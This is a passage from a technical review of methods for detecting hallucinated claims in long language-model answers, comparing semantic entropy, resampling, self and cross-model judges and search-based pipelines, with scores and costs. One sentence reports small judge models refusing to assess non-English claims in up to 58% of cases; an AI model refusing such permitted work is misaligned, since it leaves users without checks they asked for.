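| Token entropy | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.938 | 0.742 | 0.665 |
| Semantic entropy | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.910 | 0.719 | 0.654 |
| Perplexity | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.812 | 0.706 | 0.645 |
| Token entropy | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 | 0.712 | 0.647 |
| Semantic entropy | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.810 | 0.714 | 0.604 |

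Every score performed worse on both sets of long answers, and the drop is clearer in recall at a 10% false positive rate. For the smaller model, semantic entropy detected 75% of the hallucinated entities on TriviaQA, 27% on LongFact and 24% on HealthBench. On long answers, it also had no clear advantage over the two scores that need less compute, even though it uses ten continuations per span.

Results on a fourth dataset suggest that comparing repeated outputs can still work on long text, provided that each output ends in one short answer to compare. Obeso and colleagues also had the models solve problems from MATH, which take many steps but have a single final answer. They extracted the final answer from each of ten solutions and computed semantic entropy over those answers alone. Its AUROC was 0.85 for the smaller model and 0.79 for the larger one. Perplexity, based on the least probable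 token in the whole solution, had an AUROC of only 0.71 for the smaller model.

### Freedom of order and earlier errors

When Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to biographies, they considered regenerating each sentence from the text before it, but decided against it. The new versions often covered different subjects, such as the person's family in one sample and profession in the next. The model's uncertainty about which fact came next looked the same as uncertainty about the facts themselves.

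Cutting the text immediately before an entity narrows the possible continuations, but more than one can still be correct. After "Alan Turing was born in", a model can continue with "London" or "1912". Both are true and neither entails the other. If the ten continuations are split evenly between them, the span gets an entropy of 0.69, higher than in the sotorasib example, where three answers in ten were wrong.

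In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Fadeeva and colleagues divide token uncertainty into uncertainty about which claim to make next, how to word it, and what the fact is. Only uncertainty about the fact matters for fact-checking, and the other two kinds add noise. Semantic entropy reduces the noise from wording but not from the choice of claim. Fadeeva and colleagues propose *claim-conditioned probability*, a score designed to ignore both kinds of noise.

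It hasn't solved the problem. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) tested it in *IUQ* on claims from long answers by five open-weight models. On biographies, its average AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.64 for highest token entropy and 0.62 for perplexity. On LongFact, all three were close to guessing, with scores of 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55 respectively.

These LongFact results are much worse than the ones in the table above, even for the same model. With Llama-3.3-70B, highest token entropy scored 0.52 for Fan, Duan and Xu and 0.71 for Obeso and colleagues. One difference is that Fan, Duan and Xu scored claims, which contain more words than the entities Obeso and colleagues scored, including many that carry no fact. Fan, Duan and Xu also generated answers at a temperature of 1, which lets in more improbable words for reasons unrelated to factual accuracy, while Obeso and colleagues used 0.1. The two groups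 also used different LongFact prompts and labelled the answers differently, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

Errors early in an answer make later false statements look certain. A model writes each token to fit the text before it, including any mistakes. In an example from Fan, Duan and Xu, a model gets a person's profession wrong at the start of a biography and then invents a career to match. Several sampled biographies resemble one another, but all rest on the same false information. When asked about the profession in a separate conversation, the model gives inconsistent answers.

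Resampling a span with the preceding text as context makes this worse, because every continuation builds on the same earlier mistakes. If the second paragraph gives an invented founding date and the fourth repeats it, ten continuations sampled at that point in the fourth will probably all copy the date. Semantic entropy is then zero and perplexity is close to 1, so a detector might catch the first mention but will miss the second.

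In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) altered small parts of a model's output while it was still writing, to separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of length. Earlier mistakes led to more mistakes later, and the overall correctness of the earlier text mattered more than the correctness of the nearest part. Longer output also led to more mistakes, but only up to a limit. These results concern how often the model makes mistakes, not how well a detector notices them, but they confirm that later statements in a long answer depend heavily on earlier ones.

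### What else differs between the short and long tests

The fall from 0.91 on TriviaQA to 0.72 on LongFact exaggerates the effect of length, because Obeso and colleagues made their TriviaQA set unusually easy. They asked the model each question five times at a temperature of 1 and kept the question only if the model was right all five times or wrong all five times. This filter removes most borderline cases. A question the model gets right 95% of the time has a 77% chance of staying in the set, compared with 6% for one it gets right half the time. The filter also directly favours semantic entropy, because the model has already answered every question in the "right" group correctly five times in a row.

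In the tests described earlier, Janiak and colleagues used the same 8B model without such a filter. With the better labels, semantic entropy averaged 0.76 over three sets of short questions, only 0.04 above its score of 0.72 on LongFact. Perplexity scored 0.70 on NQ-Open and 0.79 on TriviaQA, and its 0.76 on LongFact lies between the two. The comparison is rough because the prompts and scoring rules differed, but it suggests that most of the apparent loss on LongFact comes from the filter. The scores of about 0.65 on HealthBench are harder to attribute to the filter, although medical questions differ from trivia in more than the length of the answers.

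The labels for the long answers are also noisier, which pulls the scores towards 0.5. A model with web search produced these labels, and it agreed with a human annotator on 84% of 50 spans.

The best probe's score limits how large this effect can be. Random label errors shrink every detector's lead over guessing by the same proportion. The probe scored 0.89 on the same LongFact labels for the 8B model, a lead of 0.39 out of a possible 0.5, so the errors can't have removed more than about a fifth of any detector's lead. Removing a fifth of semantic entropy's lead on TriviaQA would lower its score from 0.91 to about 0.82, still well above 0.72. This reasoning fails if the label errors follow a pattern, because the probe was trained on labels made the same way and may have learned the pattern.

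Obeso and colleagues also computed semantic entropy differently for short and long answers. They compared ten full answers to each TriviaQA question, but for long answers they compared fragments of a few words, which may break off mid-phrase and are harder to test for entailment. This difference, rather than the long answers themselves, could explain some of the loss in performance.

Amit and colleagues avoided both the filter and the noisy labels by giving more than 50 models tasks with exactly one correct long output, such as multiplying two matrices. A program can then check every entry. The models' confidence was often informative about whole lines of output but largely failed to separate correct entries from incorrect ones. Scoring small pieces is therefore difficult even when the labels are perfect, at least in tasks such as mathematics, code and logic.

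They also found that when models reasoned before answering, whether prompted or trained to do so, their output was more accurate but their confidence was a worse guide to which parts were correct. The leading models now reason this way, so results from older models such as LLaMA 2 and Llama 3 may overstate how well these scores work today.

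## Checking a long answer claim by claim through resampling

Semantic entropy works best on answers that make one claim, so an obvious way to extend it to long answers is to split them into claims and test whether the model repeats each one. Regenerating each sentence doesn't test this, because the new sentence often covers a different aspect of the person or topic. Researchers have instead tried asking the model questions that the claim would answer, and regenerating the whole answer to see whether the claim reappears.

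### Asking questions about each claim

Farquhar and colleagues used questions to check GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the biography.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim might answer. It writes them in two batches of three, because one batch sometimes misses an obvious part of the claim.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
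4. A program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers plus the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

Suppose the biography gives a composer's birth year as 1931, and one of the questions is when the composer was born. If the new answers are 1931, 1931 and 1934, three of the four dates, including the one in the biography, agree and the entropy is 0.56. If all four differ, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, the highest possible value.

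Farquhar and colleagues include the original claim partly to catch questions that GPT-4 has misread. But this means that if all three new answers are 1934, the entropy is 0.56, the same as if only one were, although three answers against 1931 are much stronger evidence of an error.

The method differs from the one for single sentences in two ways. DeBERTa, a small entailment model, groups the answers by a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. And because GPT-4 often declined to answer, a question gets the maximum uncertainty if more than half of its answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided".

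Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with two checks that need less computation, using claims about people who have a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage elsewhere. The first check asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The second showed GPT-4 the resampled answers and asked ten times whether the original was true. Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than either. It also left the most accurate set of claims when they discarded up to a fifth of the claims as suspect. When they discarded more, the second check did slightly better.

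This evidence is encouraging but limited. With 45 false claims and 105 true ones, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.09, or more if errors cluster within biographies. Farquhar and colleagues also report that the questions are not always well targeted and that the difficulty of writing them is the main source of errors in the procedure.

### Looking for each claim in new versions of the answer

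Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) took the other, older approach in *SelfCheckGPT*. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 new versions of each. They asked ChatGPT whether each new version supported each sentence in the original passage, and scored the sentence by the share of versions that did not support it.

The detectors' scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure on which random guessing scores the percentage of items that are false. Of the 1,908 sentences GPT-3 wrote, 73% contained an error, so guessing scored 73.0. Resampling scored 93.4, compared with 87.5 for a method based on the probability of each sentence's least likely token. A harder task was to find the completely wrong sentences, excluding passages that GPT-3 had invented throughout. On that task, guessing scored 29.7, the best method using GPT-3's own token probabilities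 scored 38.9, and resampling scored 53.2.

When Manakul and colleagues also tried replacing the 20 versions with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article, the score on the harder task rose from 53.2 to 65.3. One paragraph of outside evidence was therefore more useful than 20 more passages by the same model.

A sentence can contain both true and false statements, so later researchers applied the same idea to individual claims. Bouchard and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote 500 biographies and answers on 400 topics such as chemical elements and mountains. Each model also wrote ten new versions of every answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia.

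The simplest method they tested estimates the probability that each new version entails the claim, then averages these probabilities. A more complex one also splits the new versions into claims, links every claim to the versions that entail it, and scores claims by how central they are in the resulting network. They also tested asking one question about each claim and getting six answers to it. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models for the best variant of each method.

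| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole new versions | 0.724–0.794 | 0.669–0.718 |
| Network of claims and versions | 0.727–0.800 | 0.664–0.716 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.618–0.654 | 0.555–0.590 |
| Sentence against whole new versions | 0.652–0.716 | 0.565–0.670 |

The simple comparison was the best claim-level method or within 0.01 of the best for every model and dataset, so the network's extra computation gave almost no benefit.

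The questions did badly because many small claims don't have a question with one right answer. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. The original sentence, which lists all five professions, is easier to turn into a good question.

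This doesn't directly refute Farquhar and colleagues, who used larger claims, but it does mean that the method depends on how finely the answer is split, and pointing to a particular error requires fine splitting. Farquhar and colleagues extracted about seven claims from a biography of 442 characters, or about one for every ten words, and asked six questions per claim. Bouchard and colleagues extracted about 23 from GPT-4o mini's biographies of 96 words, or one for every four words, and asked one question per claim.

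A threshold for the simple comparison also transfers fairly well between subjects. On biographies written by Llama 4, a threshold chosen on the science and geography answers gave an F1 of 0.812, compared with 0.840 for one chosen on biographies.

Filtering claims with a detector whose AUROC is between 0.7 and 0.8 still removes many true ones. Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, which raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removed about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones.

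### When the new versions share an invented story

Comparing whole versions of an answer can miss errors because several versions can share the same early mistake and the details invented to match it. Asking questions about individual claims can partly fix this.

Fan, Duan and Xu give the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama-3.3-70B described him as an Irish architect and invented a firm, a landmark tower and two awards. All 11 claims were false. Three of the model's five versions supported the claim that he was an architect, so a simple count gives that claim a support of 0.6. But when asked for Byrne's profession in a separate session, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. All three answers were wrong, but their disagreement exposed the model's uncertainty.

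Their method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (IUQ), combines both signals. IUQ first measures the share of five versions of the answer that support a claim. The model then writes up to three questions about the claim and answers each one three times without seeing the original answer. IUQ estimates how far these answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. A contradiction also lowers confidence in later claims, but less so the further away they are. The printed formula multiplies support by the degree of contradiction, which would make a well-supported claim more uncertain than a poorly supported one, so the experiments presumably used a different version.

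Leaving out the original answer is an important difference from the method of Farquhar and colleagues, whose prompt includes the biography up to that point. With their prompt, if the model has already called Byrne an architect, that claim is in its context when it answers a question about his awards.

Fan, Duan and Xu tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 LongFact topics. The table gives average AUROC. The token entropy figure excludes GPT-4o, which did not provide the necessary probabilities.

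| Method | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | 0.638 | 0.543 |
| Share of versions that support the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

Most of the improvement over token entropy comes from counting support, and the questions add only 0.02 to 0.03. To test whether earlier text matters, Fan, Duan and Xu compared the answers with the claims that come after the one being checked. On biographies, this lowered every model's AUROC by 0.01 to 0.035, which supports their explanation.

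GPT-4o had the lowest AUROC on biographies, 0.748. Its separate answers also contradicted its biographies least often. This is only one model, but it suggests that the method may work less well when a model is more consistent, because there are fewer contradictions to detect.

### What resampling costs

The computation required depends on the number of claims C, new versions N, questions per claim Q and answers per question M.

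Comparing C claims with N new versions of the whole answer takes N generations, one call to extract the claims, and N × C entailment checks. With ten versions and 23 claims, that is ten generations, one extraction call, and 230 checks.

For Farquhar and colleagues' questions, there is one call to extract the claims, two per claim to write questions and Q × M per claim to answer them:

generations = 1 + C × (2 + Q × M)

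With six questions per claim and three answers per question, checking 23 claims takes 1 + 23 × 20 = 461 generations. Each question leaves four items to group by meaning, which takes three comparisons if they all agree and six if they all differ. Each comparison runs in both directions, so the 138 questions need between 828 and 1,656 entailment checks.

The table also shows the computation needed for an answer with five times as many claims. The IUQ figures use the averages from GPT-4o's test on biographies, about 2.2 questions per claim and three answers per question, and assume one contradiction check per question.

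| Method | Generations, 23 claims | Checks, 23 claims | Generations, 115 claims | Checks, 115 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole versions, N = 5 | 6 | 115 | 6 | 575 |
| Whole versions, N = 10 | 11 | 230 | 11 | 1,150 |
| IUQ | about 180 | about 165 | about 880 | about 830 |
| Farquhar and colleagues' questions | 461 | 828–1,656 | 2,301 | 4,140–8,280 |

The number of whole versions doesn't depend on the number of claims, but each version gets longer as the answer does. The number of questions and checks grows with the number of claims, and each check against a whole version requires reading all of it. An answer five times as long, with five times as many claims, needs five times as many of these checks, each on a text five times as long, so there is 25 times as much text to read.

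Fan, Duan and Xu report that, for each topic, writing the five versions took 1,331 tokens on average, while checking every claim in them for support took 135,597. They say that IUQ uses about 47% more tokens than the network method, but their total for the network method includes nearly 100,000 tokens for labelling claims against Wikipedia, which a detector wouldn't need in practice. Without labelling, IUQ uses about 81% more tokens than the network method. Its total is then around 254,000 tokens per topic, or about 190 for every token of text it checks.

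The checks take much less compute with a small entailment model. Bouchard and colleagues ran about 250 checks per answer with DeBERTa on a single Nvidia T4, a modest graphics processor. A dataset of 400 or 500 answers took 2.5 hours, or about 20 seconds per answer, not counting the time to write the new versions. Checking sentences instead of claims took about 4 seconds per answer but was less accurate.

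Using fewer versions also saves money with little loss in performance. Going from one version to three raised the AUROC of the simple method by 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five typically added less than 0.01. For SelfCheckGPT, cutting the number of versions from 20 to 4 reduced the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. Manakul and colleagues had warned that their method might require an impractical amount of computation. With 20 versions, a passage of eight sentences needed 160 calls to ChatGPT.

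With five versions and a small entailment model, checking a finished answer takes somewhat more compute than writing it five more times. That is reasonable for a legal brief but a lot for a free chatbot. A system can write the new versions at the same time as the original, since they depend only on the user's request, so the reader might wait only for the checks. It can't write questions about a claim until the claim exists. Neither resampling nor questioning is suitable for live checking.

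### Errors that the model repeats

Resampling more answers doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. If a model states a falsehood in 70% of its answers, the chance that ten new answers all repeat it is only 3%, so resampling will usually reveal some disagreement. If the model states the falehood in 99% of its answers, the chance is 90%, and with 20 new answers it is still 82%. Additional answers measure the 99% more precisely, but the model may repeat many true claims just as often.

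Tan, Sun and colleagues studied such errors on short trivia and science questions in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

The second result follows almost directly from the definition, since identical answers have zero entropy. Other detectors also got worse, which is more telling. The AUROC of a score based on token probabilities fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63. However, Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and some of the errors might have varied at the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

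More worryingly, they found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Resampling would therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones scores 0.81 overall if a fifth of the errors are self-consistent, but about 0.68 if half are. This weakens Farquhar and colleagues' case that confabulations are the main problem.

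*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern in answers that models gave a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model. In one class of confident errors, over 68% persisted through ten resamplings. Testing only confident answers makes errors harder to detect than usual, but readers are also least likely to suspect confident errors.

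Tan and colleagues used only short answers, so it isn't clear how common repeated errors are in long ones. *DECK* (2026) sorts errors by how consistent and how confident the model is. Its experiments also cover only short answers, but it suggests that a single biography could contain both a common misconception that the model always repeats and obscure dates that it makes up differently each time. If so, resampling would flag the dates but make the misconception look like one of the best-supported claims in the text.

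Asking questions in a separate session can expose an error that the model repeats only because of something earlier in its answer, as with Rory Byrne, but not one that it repeats in every session. A substitute that needs less computation, such as the classifiers in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), can't expose that second kind of error either. These classifiers are designed to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, and semantic entropy is already misleadingly low when the model keeps repeating the same error.

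Comparing claims with a second model's answers could reveal many errors that resampling misses. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. However, a disagreement alone doesn't show which model is right.

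## Asking a language model to judge the answer without search

Showing a language model the finished answer once and asking which statements are false takes far less computation than resampling, which requires many extra generations. The model acts as a *judge*, relying only on what it learned in training. The judge can be the model that wrote the answer or a different one.

### When the model judges its own answer

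Obeso and colleagues tested how well Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B could judge their own answers. After the model had answered, they picked a sentence from the answer and asked, in the same conversation, for a yes or no on whether it contained a hallucination. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on TriviaQA, but only between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers. The larger model did substantially better than the smaller one.

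A TriviaQA sentence has one answer to get right, while a sentence from a long answer can name several people, dates and places. Obeso and colleagues kept only sentences whose labelled entities were all true or all false. Real answers also contain mixed sentences, which are probably harder to judge, so the scores of 0.58 to 0.68 may be too high for real answers. The TriviaQA set, however, was unusually easy because it left out borderline questions. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but the scores on long answers are poor either way. Perplexity reached 0.71 to 0.76 on LongFact, although it scored entities rather than sentences.

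Bad prompting is probably not the main cause of the low scores. Obeso and colleagues tried many prompts and reported results for the best format. They also fine-tuned both models on the yes-or-no task, using 10,000 examples for long answers, but this improved the scores only slightly. They didn't train the models to reason before giving a verdict, which they suggest might work better.

Another possible cause is that any earlier mistake is still in the model's context. Moving the sentence to a new conversation would remove the mistake, but also information the judge needs. For example, the judge can't check "She won it again two years later" without knowing who won what, and when.

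### When a second model reads the answer

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested six newer or larger models as judges of other models' long answers. Each judge received the question and the answer, and had to list the claims and label each one supported or unsupported in a single call, without search.

They used two test sets. The first comes from *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh et al., 2025) and was labelled by a search pipeline. The second, FaStFact-Bench, comes from *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan et al., 2025) and contains 400 answers from four models, annotated by ten people.

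The *false support rate* is the share of unsupported claims that the judge wrongly accepts. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for finding supported claims and for finding unsupported claims. The table gives both as percentages.

| Judge, without search | False support, VeriFastScore | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore | False support, FaStFact-Bench | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
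| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.7 | 43.6 | 96.7 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.2 | 49.5 | 89.7 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-max | 74.7 | 60.1 | 58.6 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2 | 61.3 | 61.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5 | 62.7 | 41.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 42.1 | 72.2 |

About 32% of the claims in the original VeriFastScore data from these sources are unsupported, compared with about 20% in FaStFact-Bench. A judge that accepted every claim would therefore have a macro-F1 of about 40 on the first set and 44 on the second, and Qwen2.5-7B scores barely higher.

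The larger judges are more useful, but judges with similar macro-F1 scores can behave differently. For 100 FaStFact-Bench claims, 20 of them unsupported, the scores imply that Opus 4.8 flags about 22 claims, 12 of them correctly, while GPT-4.1 flags about 11 claims, 8 of them correctly. Opus 4.8 therefore catches more errors but raises over three times as many false alarms. With the same error rates, if only 5% of claims were false, which is closer to ordinary use, about one in five of Opus 4.8's flags would be correct, compared with about one in three of GPT-4.1's.

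These scores also leave out some mistakes. Zheng and colleagues matched each judge's claims to the benchmark's claims by similar wording and scored only the matches, so the false support rate doesn't count a false claim as a miss if the judge never listed it.

### Why the two test sets disagree

Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of unsupported claims on one test set and 42% on the other. The rates differ partly because "unsupported" means different things in the two sets.

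The VeriFastScore labels come from VeriScore, a pipeline that searches Google for each claim and compares it with the short snippets in the results. If the snippets don't back a claim, VeriScore labels it unsupported, even if it is true. When a judge correctly accepts such a claim from memory, its answer counts as a false support error.

Search snippets can leave out the evidence needed to check a claim. Wan and colleagues give the example of a claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets had growth figures only for scattered years, so it judged the evidence insufficient. A checker that read a full web page with sales for every year found that growth fell from 59% to 14%, which refuted the claim. Snippets can also leave out the evidence needed to support a true claim.

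True claims labelled unsupported can't easily explain the whole gap. Suppose a judge accepts 42% of false claims and 90% of true ones. For its false support rate on the VeriFastScore set to reach 68%, about 55% of the claims labelled unsupported would have to be true. The snippets probably don't lack evidence for that many true claims, so differences in the questions and answers must matter too.

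The human labels have their own problems. The evidence refutes slightly under half of the unsupported claims in FaStFact-Bench. For most of the others, the annotators found too little evidence either way. The annotators also reviewed existing verdicts from Wan and colleagues' checker, which settles many claims from a language model's own knowledge, without searching. If the annotators tended to accept these verdicts, the labels would favour judges that work the same way. Still, the annotators looked for evidence themselves where necessary, so FaStFact-Bench is the better guide to whether a claim is true.

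### Whether search is indispensable

On FaStFact-Bench, Opus 4.8 without search beat all the older search pipelines that Zheng and colleagues tested. The best of them, FIRE, had a macro-F1 of 69.3. FIRE ran on GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1 is a fairer comparison than Opus 4.8. GPT-4.1 scored 70.7 without search, so adding the search pipeline didn't raise the score.

Search may still help. FIRE accepted 48% of unsupported claims, while GPT-4.1 alone accepted 61%. FIRE also split the answers into claims very differently from the benchmark, so few of its claims matched and the two systems were effectively graded on different claims. Zheng and colleagues' search-based checker, a trained 8-billion-parameter model, scored 74.1, about two points above Opus 4.8.

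*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models with and without search. The models were given individual claims from nine datasets, some of them taken from long answers, and asked how likely each claim was to be true. Their average AUROC was 0.720 without search and 0.775 when they also saw five search snippets per claim. GPT-4.1 scored 0.840 without search, so switching to a much larger model helped more than adding search to the small ones.

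These results weaken the criticism in Obeso and colleagues' abstract, because a strong judge can check a long answer without external evidence and does about as well overall as the older pipelines. But it misses two in five unsupported claims, so it can't establish that an answer is accurate and is more useful for finding claims to look up.

### What a second reader costs

In the VeriFastScore data, an answer of about 300 tokens contains 16 claims on average, and listing them takes 278 tokens. If the instructions take 150 tokens, the question 50, and each verdict 3, a judge that lists and checks all the claims in one pass reads about 500 tokens and writes about 326.

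When the judge checks each claim in a separate call, it first lists the claims in one call. It then makes 16 more calls, reading the instructions, the question, the whole answer and one claim each time. The judge writes the same amount but reads about 8,800 tokens.

The table uses autumn 2026 list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list for developers. Newer versions of some of these models have since come out.

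| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | One pass | One call per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 2.1 cents | 10.4 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 0.85 cents | 4.2 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.43 cents | 2.1 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | 0.21 cents | 1.0 cent |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.02 cents | 0.10 cents |

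Writing the answer with Opus 5.5 would cost about 0.62 cents, and having the same model read it once as a judge costs about 0.85 cents, or $8,500 for a million answers. With GPT-6 Luna, one pass over a million answers costs about $210. Cost therefore isn't a serious objection for a law firm. A free chatbot's operator could afford the cheapest judges, but small models did badly in Zheng and colleagues' tests, and a cheap judge doesn't help if it accepts nearly everything.

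Reasoning can cost more than reading the input. If Opus 5.5 writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdicts, the cost of one pass rises from 0.85 cents to 2.9 cents. Judging the 16 claims separately, with that much reasoning for each, costs about 36 cents instead of 4.2 cents.

Separate calls also become expensive as answers get longer, because each call processes the whole answer again. For a 3,000-token answer with 160 claims, one pass with Opus 5.5 costs about 8 cents, again without reasoning, while one call per claim costs about $2.14. Anthropic charges 5% of the normal input price for text that Opus 5.5 has recently processed, which would cut the $2.14 to about 20 cents. Anthropic also halves the price of requests that can wait, but that discount doesn't help someone who needs the verdict immediately.

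Judging a finished answer adds a modest delay. Listing every claim takes about as many tokens as the answer did, so a judge that generates text at the same speed roughly doubles the wait. Reporting only the suspect claims is faster. To check an answer while it is being generated, the system would have to hold back each sentence until the judge had checked it.

### When the judge shares the writer's gaps

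A second model is most useful as a judge when it has learned facts that the first model hasn't. It can then catch even errors that the first model repeats every time. But if both models learned the same misconception from similar training data, the judge will mark it as correct.

The judge's size relative to the writer's also seems to matter. Obeso and colleagues tested a similar setup by running their probes on answers by other models. Probes on larger models consistently did better, and every probe did better on answers by smaller models than on answers by larger ones. They attribute this to large models stating true facts that smaller ones haven't learned and so can't confirm. The larger models' probes also had more trainable parameters, which may account for some of their advantage. If Obeso and colleagues are right, the strongest models are the hardest to check this way, because no better-informed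 judge exists.

Some subjects are easier to judge from memory than others. When Wan and colleagues' checker examined GPT-4o's answers, it was confident enough to judge 85% of the claims on LongFact without searching, but only 53% of those in biographies, which include people less well documented than LongFact's topics. These figures measure the checker's confidence, not its accuracy.

Vazhentsev and colleagues found that small models often refused to judge claims that weren't in English, giving refusals or similar responses in up to 58% of cases.

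A language model without search cannot verify claims about events after its training data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. If an answer names the winner of an election held that summer, GPT-6 Astra can judge whether the name is plausible but not whether it is correct. A larger model with the same cutoff could not verify the name either.

A judge that must choose between "supported" and "unsupported" cannot indicate uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues found that untrained judges are strongly biased towards "supported", so they tend to accept plausible fabrications. Wan and colleagues instead let the model answer "unsure", "likely supported" or "likely non-supported". Their system searches the web for evidence when the model gives one of these answers, or when it gives a definite verdict but assigns it a low probability.

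## Checking every claim with web search: the steps and the cost

Search-based verification can find errors that resampling misses and can check claims about events too recent to be in a judge model's training data. Most current methods of this kind build on FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, three designs from 2023 and 2024.

### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a biography of Michelangelo contains this sentence, adapted from an example in the instructions that Rajendhran and colleagues gave a model: "In 1504 he agreed to paint a fresco for Florence's city hall, beside one that Leonardo da Vinci had just begun." A full pipeline has six steps:

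1. **Extract the claims.** A language model splits the sentence into short statements. He agreed to paint a fresco for the city hall, he did so in 1504, and Leonardo had just begun one there.
2. **Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone.** "He" becomes "Michelangelo" and "there" becomes "in Florence's city hall", because a search engine has no way of knowing what the pronouns refer to.
3. **Drop what evidence can't settle.** If the next sentence calls this the most thrilling contest in the history of art, that is an opinion and there is nothing to look up.
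4. **Write a search query**, such as "Michelangelo fresco Florence city hall 1504".
5. **Retrieve evidence.** Google returns a list of pages, each with a title and a snippet of a sentence or two.
6. **Judge the claim.** A language model reads the claim next to the snippets and labels it supported or unsupported.

Judging whole sentences would take fewer calls but often give no clear verdict. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 separate facts, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

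### How FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore differ

Min and colleagues designed FActScore to compare the accuracy of different models. A text's FActScore is the fraction of its claims that a chosen source supports. They tested it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. The method wasn't meant to warn readers about particular errors, but it can serve as a detector because it labels each claim as supported or not.

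FActScore needs only steps 1, 5 and 6. It compares every claim with the Wikipedia article about the person, so a claim like "His notable film credits include *The Game*" is clear enough without the actor's name. A retrieval program picks the most relevant passages from the article. A language model then reads the passages and the claim and answers the question "True or False?"

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extended this approach beyond biographies in 2024 by replacing Wikipedia with Google. Because it has no fixed article to read, it has to rewrite vague claims, which takes one model call per claim. Another call decides whether the claim is relevant to the user's question. For each remaining claim, SAFE writes and runs up to five search queries, one at a time, then makes a final call for the verdict.

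*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) argues that SAFE spends much of this effort on claims that aren't worth checking. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place", from a sentence that called Longwood House one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. SAFE's relevance check doesn't reliably remove such claims. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts, the check removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

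VeriScore, an alternative, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. The model that extracts the claims receives the user's question, up to three sentences before the current one and up to one after it. This context lets it replace pronouns and skip opinions, advice and fiction in the same call. VeriScore then uses the claim itself as the search query and retrieves up to ten results. When three human raters compared claim lists from the two methods, they preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments.

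| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it extracts | All | All | Verifiable ones only |
| Rewriting | None | One call per claim | During extraction |
| Filtering | None | One call per claim | During extraction |
| Evidence | Wikipedia passages | Google snippets | Google snippets |
| Lookups per claim | 1 | Up to 5 | 1 |

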